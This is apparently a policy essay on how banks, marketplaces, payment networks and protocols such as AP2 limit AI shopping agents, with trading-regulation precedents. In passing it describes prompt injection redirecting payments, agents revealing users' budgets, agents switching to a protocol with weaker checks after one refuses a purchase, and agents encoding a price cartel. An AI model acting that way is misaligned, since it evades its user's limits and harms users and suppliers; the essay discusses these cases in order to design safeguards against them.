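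There is better evidence that banks are blocking AI agents than that agents behave in the ways said to justify the blocks. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced his bank's position on an earnings call on 13 October. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports his view that unrestricted access would expose clients and the bank to unacceptable risks. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed that major banks were blocking agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Morgan Stanley has also blocked them, and Mills names Bank of America and Citi among the banks that restrict them.

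The claim that agents ignored their instructions rests on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Neither Mills nor Dunya News mentions a customer who lost money.

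A bank may also be unable to tell when an agent has disobeyed its user. Suppose a parent tells an agent to pay the balance due on a holiday, and the agent moves $400 out of savings because the current account is short. The bank's records would show an unexpected transfer followed by a payment, whether the agent had exceeded its instructions, taken a sensible step towards the goal or been hijacked by a thief. Mills's own sources say that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Some of the alarming reports may therefore describe agents doing what their users wanted.

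This uncertainty still supports some caution. A bank that can't tell a helpful agent from a thief's can't block one without blocking the other. If one in a thousand transfers by agents were fraudulent and each fraud cost $5,000, the expected loss would be $5 per transfer, which is probably more than most customers gain by having an agent make the transfer. Only the banks could publish the real fraud rate, and none has.

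The broker Charles Schwab blocks AI agents, and its chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of those blocked. He says "it's not many", and that Schwab blocks them to keep control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication, which checks that the person logging in is the customer, is a security matter, but control over the experience is at least partly commercial, because a customer who banks through an agent never sees the broker's app or the products it advertises.

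Mills reports that most banks have allowed agents read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can look at balances and transactions but can't move money. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken the same access. This is enough for a family that wants to know whether it can afford a holiday, and it prevents unauthorised transfers even if the agent misbehaves. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills needs one with more than read-only access.

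That customer can either do without agent payments or share a password with the agent, which gives it every power the customer has. Sharing a password also makes it harder to decide who pays if money goes missing. A complete ban on payments by agents may therefore push the most determined customers towards the riskiest method. A limited account like Robinhood's would be safer for them and would give the bank a record of which actions were the agent's.

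### Security or the exclusion of rivals

Platforms have a good claim to enforce limits. A bank can stop a transfer before the money leaves, and a marketplace can cancel an order before anyone ships it. They can also see in their own systems when one agent opens 400 accounts overnight or checks a price every second. The agent's developer might see the same pattern, but the developer may be careless or dishonest, and a platform can't inspect every developer.

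They know only what happens on those systems. Amazon can see that Comet chose a slower delivery, but it doesn't know whether the customer asked for the cheapest one. Its complaint that the Assistant might choose badly is a poor reason for a ban, because the customer bears most of that loss and can stop using the Assistant. Amazon has a stronger case for limits that prevent losses to itself or its sellers, such as those from excessive returns or fraudulent orders.

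Platforms' motives are harder to trust. When Amazon sued Perplexity, Perplexity said that easier shopping would mean more transactions and happier customers, but that Amazon was more interested in showing them advertisements. *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (Insurance Journal, 2025), which reports this response, notes that Amazon was developing rival tools, including Rufus, an assistant that recommends products and manages carts. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot.

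An invented example shows how an agent could threaten this income. A shopper buys a sponsored kettle for $30. The seller pays the marketplace a 15% commission, or $4.50, plus $2 for the advertisement, so the marketplace earns $6.50. If an agent instead ignores the advertisement and buys an equally good kettle for $26, the marketplace earns only a $3.90 commission. The shopper saves $4, and the marketplace earns $2.60 less than it would have from the sponsored sale.

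A marketplace in this position would want to block outside agents even if they were perfectly secure, but its security concerns could still be true. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that anything users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Both statements can be true, because Meta could store a password that the model never reads. Neither statement shows outsiders whether the storage is safe, though an independent engineer could examine it.

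Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Its motives of serving customers and making money are almost impossible to separate here, because personalised suggestions can both help a customer find the right size of vacuum bag and steer them to whatever earns Amazon the most.

Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying that both should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The comparison works for a shop that sells its own goods. But Amazon and eBay also host independent sellers, and when they refuse an agent, they refuse on behalf of those sellers, some of whom would presumably be glad of the customers Muse brings. The same principle would require Amazon to leave out any brand that didn't want to appear in "Buy For Me", its own service for shopping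 across brands within its app.

A regulator or court trying to tell security from exclusion could check whether the platform's own agent and its partners' agents follow the same rules as outsiders, and whether an excluded agent has any way to qualify. eBay's agreement does poorly on the second point because it requires eBay's permission but gives no standard for earning it. Meta could fix the identification and password faults that Amazon complains about. But Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and insists that a provider has the right to decide whether to participate, so fixing the faults might not get Muse admitted.

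Blocking agents discourages developers from identifying them. Smith noted that the user-agent string Amazon wanted from Comet would have allowed Amazon to block it. When a platform blocks agents that are honestly labeled, developers may keep access by disguising theirs as ordinary browsers, which leaves the platform with the agents that are hardest to monitor. More developers would identify their agents if doing so gave them a reasonable chance of being admitted.

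### Whether platforms should have to admit agents

The Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* distinguishes whom an agent acts for from where it may act. A parent can authorise an agent to buy a kettle on their behalf but can't give it permission to enter someone else's shop. The district judge's finding that Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's reflects the same distinction. The Ninth Circuit attributed the visit to the customer, and its footnote left Amazon free to set conditions on customers' visits.

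The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose mandated access, which would require platforms to let users' agents in. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, has replied that such a mandate is premature.

The case for a mandate is strongest where customers can't easily go elsewhere. If a small kettle shop turns away agents, the parent's agent can buy from another shop. It is much harder to move a mortgage, a salary and a dozen direct debits to a bank that accepts agents, and a seller that depends on Amazon can't easily move its customers to another marketplace. Delaying a mandate also favours the platform's own agent, which gains customers and learns from their purchases while outsiders are excluded. A rival admitted three years later may find that few people want to switch.

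Lawmakers also have good reasons to wait before requiring platforms to admit agents. Such a law would have to define an acceptable agent, and banks can't yet reliably tell one agent from another. If lawmakers chose a method of identification now, platforms might have to keep using it after engineers had found a better one. The courts haven't finished deciding the Perplexity case, and platforms are still experimenting. eBay has admitted some agents by agreement, and many banks are opening their accounts to read-only agents. Lawmakers could learn from these experiments which restrictions prevent losses, provided that the platforms publish what they find.

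The disagreement narrows if the duty depends on what the agent does. An identified agent that searches a marketplace and fills a cart creates little risk for the marketplace beyond extra traffic, which a rate limit can control. If the same agent empties a savings account, the customer may never recover the money. A mandate could begin with searching and reading, then extend to purchases that include a review step or draw on a separate account with a low balance. Full control of a bank account could wait until banks can verify which agent is acting and what its user has authorised.

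Platforms would keep the power to suspend an agent that behaves suspiciously, but they would have to apply the same conditions to their own agents and record a reason for each refusal, as *Delegation Rights* proposes. Amazon could still require Muse to identify itself and prove that it stores passwords safely. If Muse met those conditions, Amazon could not exclude it for skipping advertisements.

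## Limits built into payment networks and protocols

A marketplace controls only what happens on its own site. Visa and Mastercard carry payments for millions of merchants, so a limit built into one of these networks applies wherever an agent pays through it. A protocol, a technical standard that agents, merchants and payment providers share, can extend a limit to several networks.

### How Visa checks an agent's payment

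When Visa announced its arrangement with OpenAI in June 2026, its chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, showed a ChatGPT user asking for wireless headphones for less than $150, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026). Visa's documents for developers, together with Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), a manual from a Visa subsidiary, explain how the network would handle such a purchase:

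1. **Registration.** The developer gives Visa its company details and enters the agent in Visa's registry, so that Visa can recognise the agent's digital signature.
2. **Enrolment.** The user adds a card and proves their identity to the bank that issued it. Visa replaces the card number with a token that only this agent can use. The user also creates a passkey, which their phone or computer unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
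3. **Instruction.** The agent sends Visa a description of the purchase, the $150 maximum and an expiry time. The user confirms the instruction with the passkey.
4. **Credential.** The agent finds headphones for $129 and asks for a payment credential, naming the shop and the exact amount. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with the instruction.
5. **Payment.** The shop sends the charge through its bank. Visa compares the charge with the agent's request, and the user's bank approves or declines it.
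6. **Confirmation.** The agent reports the outcome to Visa, which leaves a record for any dispute.

In Cybersource's version, the user also picks the headphones and the card from lists before step 4, so the agent decides very little alone.

Visa describes the two comparisons as validating each step of the purchase. The first should stop an agent that asks for $180, and the second should stop a shop that tries to charge $149 for the $129 headphones. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the agent's signature.

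Checks on where the agent shops and what it buys are weaker. Cybersource requires an amount and an expiry time in every instruction, but the merchant's name is optional, and the field is for a "preferred" merchant, which sounds more like a hint than a restriction. Even a strict rule works only if Visa can match the shop the agent named to the shop that sent the charge. The agent and the shop's bank may identify the same shop differently, and Visa lists a way to link their identifiers among the system's requirements.

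A card network normally receives the shop's name and the total, but not a list of the items, so a payment of $129 for the wrong headphones would pass. Cybersource lets an agent attach each product's refund and cancellation policies when requesting the credential, and a network could use these to enforce a rule against nonrefundable purchases. But this information is optional and comes from the agent, which may have misread the policy.

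### The arrangement with OpenAI

Visa (2026) says it will enforce the limits that OpenAI's users choose, including restrictions on merchant categories. For example, a user could allow only airlines and hotels. That limit would stop a hijacked agent from buying gift cards at an electronics shop, but it wouldn't affect which flight the agent chose.

OpenAI adds its own limit by allowing agents to use a customer's card only at merchants it has approved, Global News reported. Because Visa's network is so large, OpenAI's list could restrict agents far more than any limits the user selects. The list also gives OpenAI the same power over merchants that marketplaces have over agents.

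During the test phase, users must approve each payment, but Forestell expects that to change. In remarks quoted by The Next Web, Forestell said that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" A thousand approvals would be weak evidence that the agent can be trusted to buy without approval, because the user may have stopped reading the requests after the first fifty. A better test would be how many of those purchases the user later returned or disputed.

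Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, uses tokens that identify every payment an agent makes. Mastercard says even recurring payments stay within the permissions and limits the user defined. It has also published Verifiable Intent, a specification for a single record of who authorised the agent, what they told it to do and what it did with the merchant. Mastercard intends this record to help settle disputes.

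Both networks have good reasons to stop fraud, since people abandon payment methods they don't trust. Both can also see patterns across shops that no single merchant can. They have less reason to stop a foolish purchase, such as a hotel too far from the beach, because they earn fees from payments and someone else bears the loss.

### What the user signs

Visa's instruction goes to one network, while in Google's protocol AP2 the instruction becomes a signed mandate that merchants and payment companies can check for themselves. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the payment companies and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card.

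A user who is present approves the exact basket and price, while one who will be absent approves conditions, such as "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". AP2 calls mandates with such conditions "open". When the agent finds a match, the merchant signs an offer that lists the items and the price. The agent then uses its own cryptographic key to sign a "closed" version of each mandate, which applies only to that offer.

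The merchant compares its offer with the conditions in the checkout mandate, while the credential provider and the network check the payment conditions. If a condition fails, they refuse the purchase and return a signed receipt that gives the reason. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's conditions can require the user to come back and confirm.

Splitting the mandate in two also helps hide the user's budget, which agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues sometimes revealed to sellers. Under AP2, the maximum price is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't need to see it before the price is agreed. But the merchant's payment processor receives the payment mandate afterwards, and a large merchant may be its own processor. It could then learn how much more the customer was willing to pay and remember this for the next sale.

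### The holiday as a mandate

The parent with a $5,000 budget would need at least two pairs of mandates, one for the flights and one for the hotel, because AP2's check on items can't spread one checkout mandate over several purchases. Suppose the parent allows $2,600 for the flights and $2,400 for the hotel. The mandates for the flights might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Who checks it |
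|---|---|---|
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | One named airline | The airline |
| `checkout.line_items` | Four tickets on any of three listed flights leaving on 11 June, and two checked bags | The airline |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | The same airline | The credential provider and network |
| `payment.amount_range` | No more than $2,600 | The credential provider and network |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | The family's credit card | The credential provider and network |
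| `payment.execution_date` | No later than 30 April | The credential provider and network |
| `payment.reference` | A code that ties the payment to the checkout mandate | The credential provider and network |
| `cnf` | The public half of the agent's key | Everyone who receives the mandate |
| `exp` | Midnight on 30 April | Everyone who receives the mandate |

Splitting the budget makes the limit less flexible. If the flights cost $2,300, the unused $300 can't be spent on the hotel unless the parent signs a new mandate. AP2 has a field for a total budget, but it covers only repeated payments under one mandate.

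The standard fields also omit much of what matters when booking a holiday. `payment.execution_date` is the day the money moves, not the day of travel. The parent can control the travel date only by listing particular flights, so the agent must find suitable flights before the parent signs. No standard field covers refundability or distance from the beach.

| What goes wrong | What the checks do |
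|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $2,900 for the flights | Stop it |
| A web page tricks the agent into paying a fake travel shop | Stop it |
| A thief copies the mandate but doesn't have the agent's key | Stop it |
| The mandate lists flights on 11 June and the agent picks one on 18 June | Stop it |
| The agent misreads the weekend and lists flights on 18 June in the mandate | Let it pass if the parent approves the mandate |
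| The airline's counteroffer removes the bags | Stop it if the mandate lists the bags as separate items; let it pass if they are only part of the ticket's description |
| The hotel is 40 minutes from the beach | Let it pass if the mandate allows that hotel |
| The agent buys the same tickets twice | May let it pass |

The last error is possible because AP2 relies largely on the agent's own software to prevent it. The software must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate until it has proof that the first one failed. Credential providers and networks may refuse the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent's developer wrote this software badly, two payments of $2,300 could each satisfy the $2,600 limit. A credential provider that receives both requests could easily catch the duplicate, so AP2 should require credential providers to check for duplicates.

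The airline that checks for the missing bags also gains from removing them. AP2 requires deterministic code to do the checking, but the conflict of interest remains because the airline runs the code. Someone else can later repeat the check on the signed documents, which provides protection against a dishonest airline.

AP2 lets anyone add a new condition, such as "refundable fares only", by defining its name, its data format and a way to test it. A merchant that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is safer, but it makes new conditions inconvenient at first. If only two of ten merchants recognised the refund condition, the parent would have to approve purchases from the other eight personally or let the agent buy without the condition.

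AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an AI agent into following someone else's orders. They therefore aim to limit the damage. In the flight example, a deceived agent should at worst be able to spend $2,600 in one purchase on the wrong listed tickets at an airline the parent chose. That is much better than losing control of the card, but it may still be a serious loss for the family.

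### What remains for a dispute

After the purchase, the parties hold the two mandates, the merchant's signed offer and a receipt for each mandate. Codes calculated from the documents link them, so altering any document breaks the link. Whoever settles a dispute, such as the card network, can check what the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted.

If the mandate listed 11 June and the airline sold a ticket for 18 June, the documents prove that the airline's check failed. If the mandate listed 18 June, they prove that the parent approved the wrong date. They don't show that the agent misunderstood the parent's request for "the long weekend", because AP2's standard fields have no place for the user's original words. Cybersource's instruction has an optional field for the user's prompt. The prompt would be valuable evidence in this dispute, and the field should probably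 be compulsory for purchases the user doesn't see.

The evidence also depends on who signed the mandate. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a credential from an independent issuer, such as a bank. In another, the company that provides the agent signs after obtaining the user's consent, and merchants trust that company. The second version is easier to set up, but if the agent makes a mistake, the company that provides it also produces the proof that the user agreed to the purchase. A family that disputes a purchase would be in a stronger position if its bank had recorded the approval.

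AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents, how the parties retrieve them or who wins the dispute. A holiday booked in January may go wrong in June, and by then a small hotel could have deleted its copy.

### Limits that a blockchain enforces

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital money and release it only when the conditions in its code are met. A bank can make exceptions to its own rules, but nobody can override a smart contract unless its code allows them to.

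Suppose the parent puts $5,000 in digital dollars into a contract with three limits. A spending allowance lets the agent spend up to $400 a day. The agent's key expires after seven days. The agent can request a larger payment, but the contract waits 24 hours before sending it, and the parent can cancel it during that time.

If a thief steals the key at the start of the fifth day, the allowance and the expiry date limit the immediate loss to $1,200. The thief could also request the remaining $3,800. The parent would have a day to notice and cancel, but that helps little if they don't read notifications on holiday. The same delay applies to the family's $2,300 flights, and the fare may rise in the meantime.

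These limits control the amount and timing of payments about as well as a bank's limits do, but they are no better at judging a purchase. The contract can confirm that $900 went to a listed hotel's payment address, but it cannot check where the hotel is or whether it has a room unless someone supplies that information. A contract could hold the money until a travel company confirmed the booking, but whoever controlled the confirmation would then control the release of the money.

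Mistakes are also harder to reverse on a blockchain. A cardholder can ask the bank to recover a payment, but a blockchain payment is usually final unless the contract provides for refunds. The blockchain runs the contract's code exactly as written, even if an error locks up the money or lets a thief take it.

Smart contracts and mandates can work together. AP2's sample programs include an unsupervised purchase through x402, a standard for paying in digital money. The samples use mock payment providers, so they show the sequence of steps but don't test how well the limits work against real thieves or careless merchants.

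*AgentCity* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents write their own rules in code. This is attractive when many agents with different owners share something scarce. Fifty delivery agents competing for ten loading bays could agree that none may reserve more than one bay an hour, and a contract could enforce the rule immediately. Their owners would need weeks of meetings to agree on the same rule.

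But agents that write rules will tend to write rules that suit their owners. The three manufacturers' agents that wanted to pay no more than $80 for a $100 part could put that ceiling into a contract. The contract would reject any higher bid, which would make the cartel more reliable than one based on trust. The suppliers would lose money and have no say in the rule. It would be safer for agents to write rules that affect only their owners, and for a person to review any rule that affects outsiders. Someone would still have to decide which rules affect outsiders, and the agents' owners have a reason to claim that as few as possible do.

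### What an agent's identity proves

A merchant that receives an order from an agent wants to know whose software it is, whom it is buying for and what it may do. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says merchants struggle to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots and to know whether the customer authorised a purchase.

Chan and colleagues distinguish between linking an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it and certifying facts about the agent itself, such as how it behaves. Today's payment systems are much better at the first. When an agent asks Visa for a credential, its signature links the request to a registered developer. The user's passkey shows that someone unlocked that user's device, and the signed instruction records what the agent is authorized to do.

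A signature, a PIN and an instruction can all be genuine when the purchase is wrong. The signature shows that someone used the registered key, but a developer can replace the model behind that key overnight. A child may know the PIN to a parent's phone, and the instruction may give the wrong date. An identity check helps establish whom to pursue after something goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the agent is working properly during the purchase.

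Small developers can reach Visa through an intermediary, which holds the network's identifier and passes on their requests. This makes it easier for them to enter the market, but what Visa knows about them then depends partly on how carefully the intermediary checks them.

On the day it announced the OpenAI arrangement, Visa (2026) introduced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them. If the scores reflect an agent's refunds and disputes at thousands of shops, they could give a merchant information about its behaviour that a signature can't. But a new agent would have no history, and a developer could discard an agent with a bad score and register another, so the scores would have to apply to the developer as well as the agent.

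AP2 instead tries to make purchases safe even if the merchant knows nothing about the agent, and leaves identification to other protocols. This is sensible for theft and overspending, which a mandate can limit no matter who built the agent. It does less to protect hotels from an agent that reserves hundreds of rooms and then cancels them, since every reservation might comply with a valid mandate. To stop that, the hotels would need to recognise the agent when it returned.

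### Who writes the protocols

The companies that sell payment services and AI agents write most of these rules. Google created AP2 and has moved further work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards such as passkeys. Visa has its own protocol for recognising agents, and the companies involved include Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent openly and designed it to work with AP2. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* names Google, Fiserv, IBM, Checkout.com, Basis Theory and Getnet as supporters, none of which represents shoppers.

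An open specification gives outsiders some influence. A consumer group could write the "refundable fares only" condition and publish it for AP2. But airlines would have to add it to their systems, and an airline that profits from nonrefundable tickets has little reason to.

Wagman's claim that private standards handle identity well and liability badly is mostly right about the protocols. AP2's mandates and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both tie a purchase to a user's approval, but neither specifies who is liable. Dispute resolution is outside the scope of both specifications, according to AP2's documentation and a copy of Mastercard's on Ecosyste.ms. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks assign responsibility.

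However, the networks do assign losses, as they did with chip cards. Cybersource says that payments approved with a passkey can qualify for a liability shift, which for online card payments usually moves fraud losses from the merchant to the bank that issued the card. Private rules can therefore assign liability when it depends on who approved the payment. If the passkey shows that the real cardholder did, the merchant has met its responsibility.

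Private rules are much weaker when everyone is who they claim to be but the agent chose badly. According to Global News, Forestell said Visa will judge disputes as it always has, by asking whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell acknowledged that the rules might have to change if both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", and said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent this.

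If a parent asks an agent to book flights and the agent misreads the date, the airline can sell valid tickets for the wrong weekend. Better data can show where the error occurred, but it won't prevent every misunderstanding or settle who pays for the tickets.

Visa could assign responsibility for agents' errors more easily than a standards body could. Developers now have to join Visa's programme before their agents can use it, so Visa could require them to accept responsibility for certain errors as a condition of joining. For example, a developer might have to refund a purchase when the user's recorded prompt gave one date and the agent's mandate gave another. A developer as large as OpenAI could threaten to take its customers to Mastercard, so Visa would find it easier to impose such a rule if Mastercard had to do the same.

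### Choosing a protocol with weaker limits

Merchants increasingly accept several protocols at once. In April 2026, Visa introduced a service that lets merchants accept payments that agents start through several competing protocols, including Visa's own, according to The Paypers. PYMNTS's *Visa Aims to Give Businesses Agentic Commerce On-Ramp* describes the service as also open to different networks. This saves a small shop from building a separate connection for each protocol, but gives agents more routes to the same purchase.

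Suppose the parent's AP2 mandate allows only refundable fares, and the airline doesn't recognise that condition. AP2 rejects the purchase, and the agent has to go back to the parent. But the airline also accepts a simpler protocol that checks only the price. An agent told to finish the job without bothering anyone may try that protocol next, even if it is neither malicious nor hijacked, because it lets the agent complete the purchase after AP2 has refused.

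An ordinary checkout page limits an agent even less. An agent that controls a web browser and has the parent's card number can enter it as a person would, without having to present a mandate.

Developers and merchants may prefer routes with weaker checks too. A developer wants its agent to complete purchases, and a merchant loses a sale whenever a check blocks an order. If a strict protocol rejects 5% of the orders that customers want and a lax one rejects 1%, a merchant with 10,000 such orders a month gains 400 sales by steering agents to the lax one. Users and banks bear most of the losses from the additional mistaken purchases that the lax protocol allows.

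The best protection is to attach the limit to the payment credential instead of the protocol. If the parent never gives the agent the card number, and the credential provider releases a token only for purchases that meet the mandate, the agent can't avoid the limit by switching protocols. The provider would apply the same $2,600 maximum and list of merchants to every request. It could enforce the refund rule only if the merchant sent information about the fare. If that information was missing, it could refuse the payment and ask the parent.

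Banks and card networks could also discourage payment routes with weak checks by changing who bears the losses, as the card industry did with chip cards. If a user's bank supports mandates and a merchant accepts an agent's order without checking one, the merchant would bear the loss from any purchase that the mandate would have stopped. Merchants would then have a reason to weigh losses from bad sales against the gain from extra ones. The rule would not affect an agent that pays with digital money it controls itself, because no bank or card network handles the payment.

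## Rules for automated trading as a precedent

Payment networks and protocol designers decide for themselves which limits to build in, but in American share trading the law has required limits on automated orders since 2011. The rules predate today's AI agents but deal with a similar problem, software that can commit its owner's money faster than a person can check.

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a fund has to trade there through one. By 2010, some brokers let customers' computers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. Traders called this "naked access", and by one estimate it made up 38% of daily share trading. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until afterwards.

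The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, calculated how quickly automated trading could go wrong. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have placed orders worth $720 million.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended naked access by adopting Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. A broker must check every order automatically before it reaches the exchange, and reject any that:

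- would take the customer over a credit limit, or the broker over a limit on its own trading;
- looks like a mistake, because the price or size is abnormal or the order repeats an earlier one;
- breaks a rule that applies before trading, such as a halt in that share.

The SEC decides which kinds of limit brokers must impose, and the broker sets their values. For example, the broker chooses a credit limit for each customer after examining the customer's finances and trading patterns. The customer can't change the limit or switch it off, because the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software only from a company that is independent of the customer. The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran the controls would in effect be "policing itself".

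Brokers do well on several of the tests for a limit-setter. They know the customer's finances, face the immediate financial risk of the customer's orders and can block an order in time. But the credit limit mainly protects the broker and the market. A customer with $20,000 in savings could lose all of it on foolish trades without going over the limit.

The rule also helped brokers who had refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC worried that they would have to offer it to keep their customers, and a rule that binds every broker removes that pressure. Similarly, a developer that would lose users by keeping approval prompts in its shopping agent might welcome a rule that its competitors also had to follow.

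Brokers must count orders when they send them, before knowing which will result in trades. They may count an order at less than its full value if good evidence shows that few such orders go through. A broker can also divide a customer's limit among exchanges, for example $1 million into $200,000 at each of five. It then can't move an unused amount from one exchange to another, just as the family with two AP2 mandates couldn't put money it saved on flights toward the hotel.

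### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to comply with the rule, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a piece of code in its order router, the program that sends orders to the market, and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly, and certain customer orders then set off the broken function.

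The router no longer tracked whether it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares and ended up with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

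Most obviously, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the router should never buy 5,000. Knight also hadn't connected the account that received the shares to the automatic controls on the firm's total exposure, so its overall capital limit didn't stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

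Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. It had a very strong financial reason to prevent the failure, but when it reviewed its existing controls, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It gave too little thought to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Having to bear its own losses does little to make a firm guard against a danger that nobody there has considered.

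The legal requirement didn't prevent the failure either. The SEC's case over the failure was its first under the rule, and it came after the money was lost. Regulators or card networks that require limits on AI agents should therefore test those limits, for instance by sending a payment above the limit and checking that the bank refuses it.

The fault at Knight also strengthens the case for having credential providers check for duplicate payments under AP2, because a separate check would still work when the agent's software had lost track of what it had bought.

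### Price bands and trading halts

A broker sees only its own customers' orders, and orders that are reasonable one by one can still cause a crash together. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon afterwards. The exchanges and the SEC responded with limits that apply to everyone trading a share.

For most large companies, trades must now take place within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes, except near the end of the day, when the band is wider. If the average is $100, nobody can buy at $106 or sell at $94. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Trading across the whole market normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and ends for the day if it falls 20%.

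In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A price band would have blocked the worst of those trades, whatever had caused them.

Bands are useful against AI agents for the same reason. Suppose 10,000 people's agents read the same rumour and each tries to buy $500 of shares in a small company. Every order is well within its owner's limit, but together they come to $5 million and could push the price far above a sensible value. A band slows the rise and gives people time to check the rumour, but a pause also stops investors who have good reasons to trade.

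European exchanges have similar duties. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the copy held by the FCA, the British regulator, requires them to have policies for managing volatility and suspending a member's access, and to set out their members' duty to operate a kill switch.

### Hard blocks, kill switches and testing

The EU regulates automated trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is non-binding guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. It explains that firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages a program sends, and how often it repeats a strategy without a person stepping in.

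These limits must be "hard blocks", which a trader can't override on the spot, even with a colleague's consent. Changing one requires a review that involves the firm's risk and compliance staff. Traders must not get around a block by splitting a large order into small ones, so the firm has to check the running total against the original order, the kind of check that would have caught the fault in Knight's router.

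ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower threshold. Ideally, the trader has to do something active to dismiss the warning, such as retyping the order. A parent could set a soft block at $500 and a hard one at $2,600. Retyping "$900, nonrefundable" might catch more mistakes than tapping "approve", though people may learn to do that without thinking too.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. For this to work, the firm needs to know which program, trader or client each order came from. The switch doesn't reverse completed trades. Somebody also has to decide to use it, and Knight lacked adequate written procedures to guide employees through a serious technical failure.

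Firms must test a trading strategy before they use it and again after any material change. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier as changes that should prompt a new test, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. The same approach would suit shopping agents, whose developers can replace the underlying model overnight. But tests will cover a smaller share of what a shopping agent may encounter, because it reads web pages that anyone can write, while a trading program receives mostly numbers.

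EU trading rules rely less on human approval than Shopify, which lets an agent's order go through once a person has reviewed it. Under the EU rules, an order remains algorithmic even if a trader approves it, as long as a program chose its timing, price or quantity, so the firm must keep all its other controls. This is the safer approach, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few dangerous commands.

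Not every firm follows these rules well. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, EU regulators examined firms' controls. They found that most firms had controls, but that practices varied and were "not always robust".

### The dispute over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures and other derivatives, tried to go further in 2015, when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the proposed rules would have required some trading firms to register even though they held no customers' money, prescribed specific risk controls, and made firms give the agency their source code without a subpoena.

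The code was the most sensitive part, because a firm's trading program may be its most valuable possession and firms feared that competitors could get a copy kept for the government. The CFTC received more than 160 comments, most of them opposed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*.

In June 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal and advanced a replacement. *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), published by the futures industry's association, FIA, reported that the replacement was based on extensive discussions with market participants, including FIA members. The final version, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), sets three broad principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, must check orders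 before they trade, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

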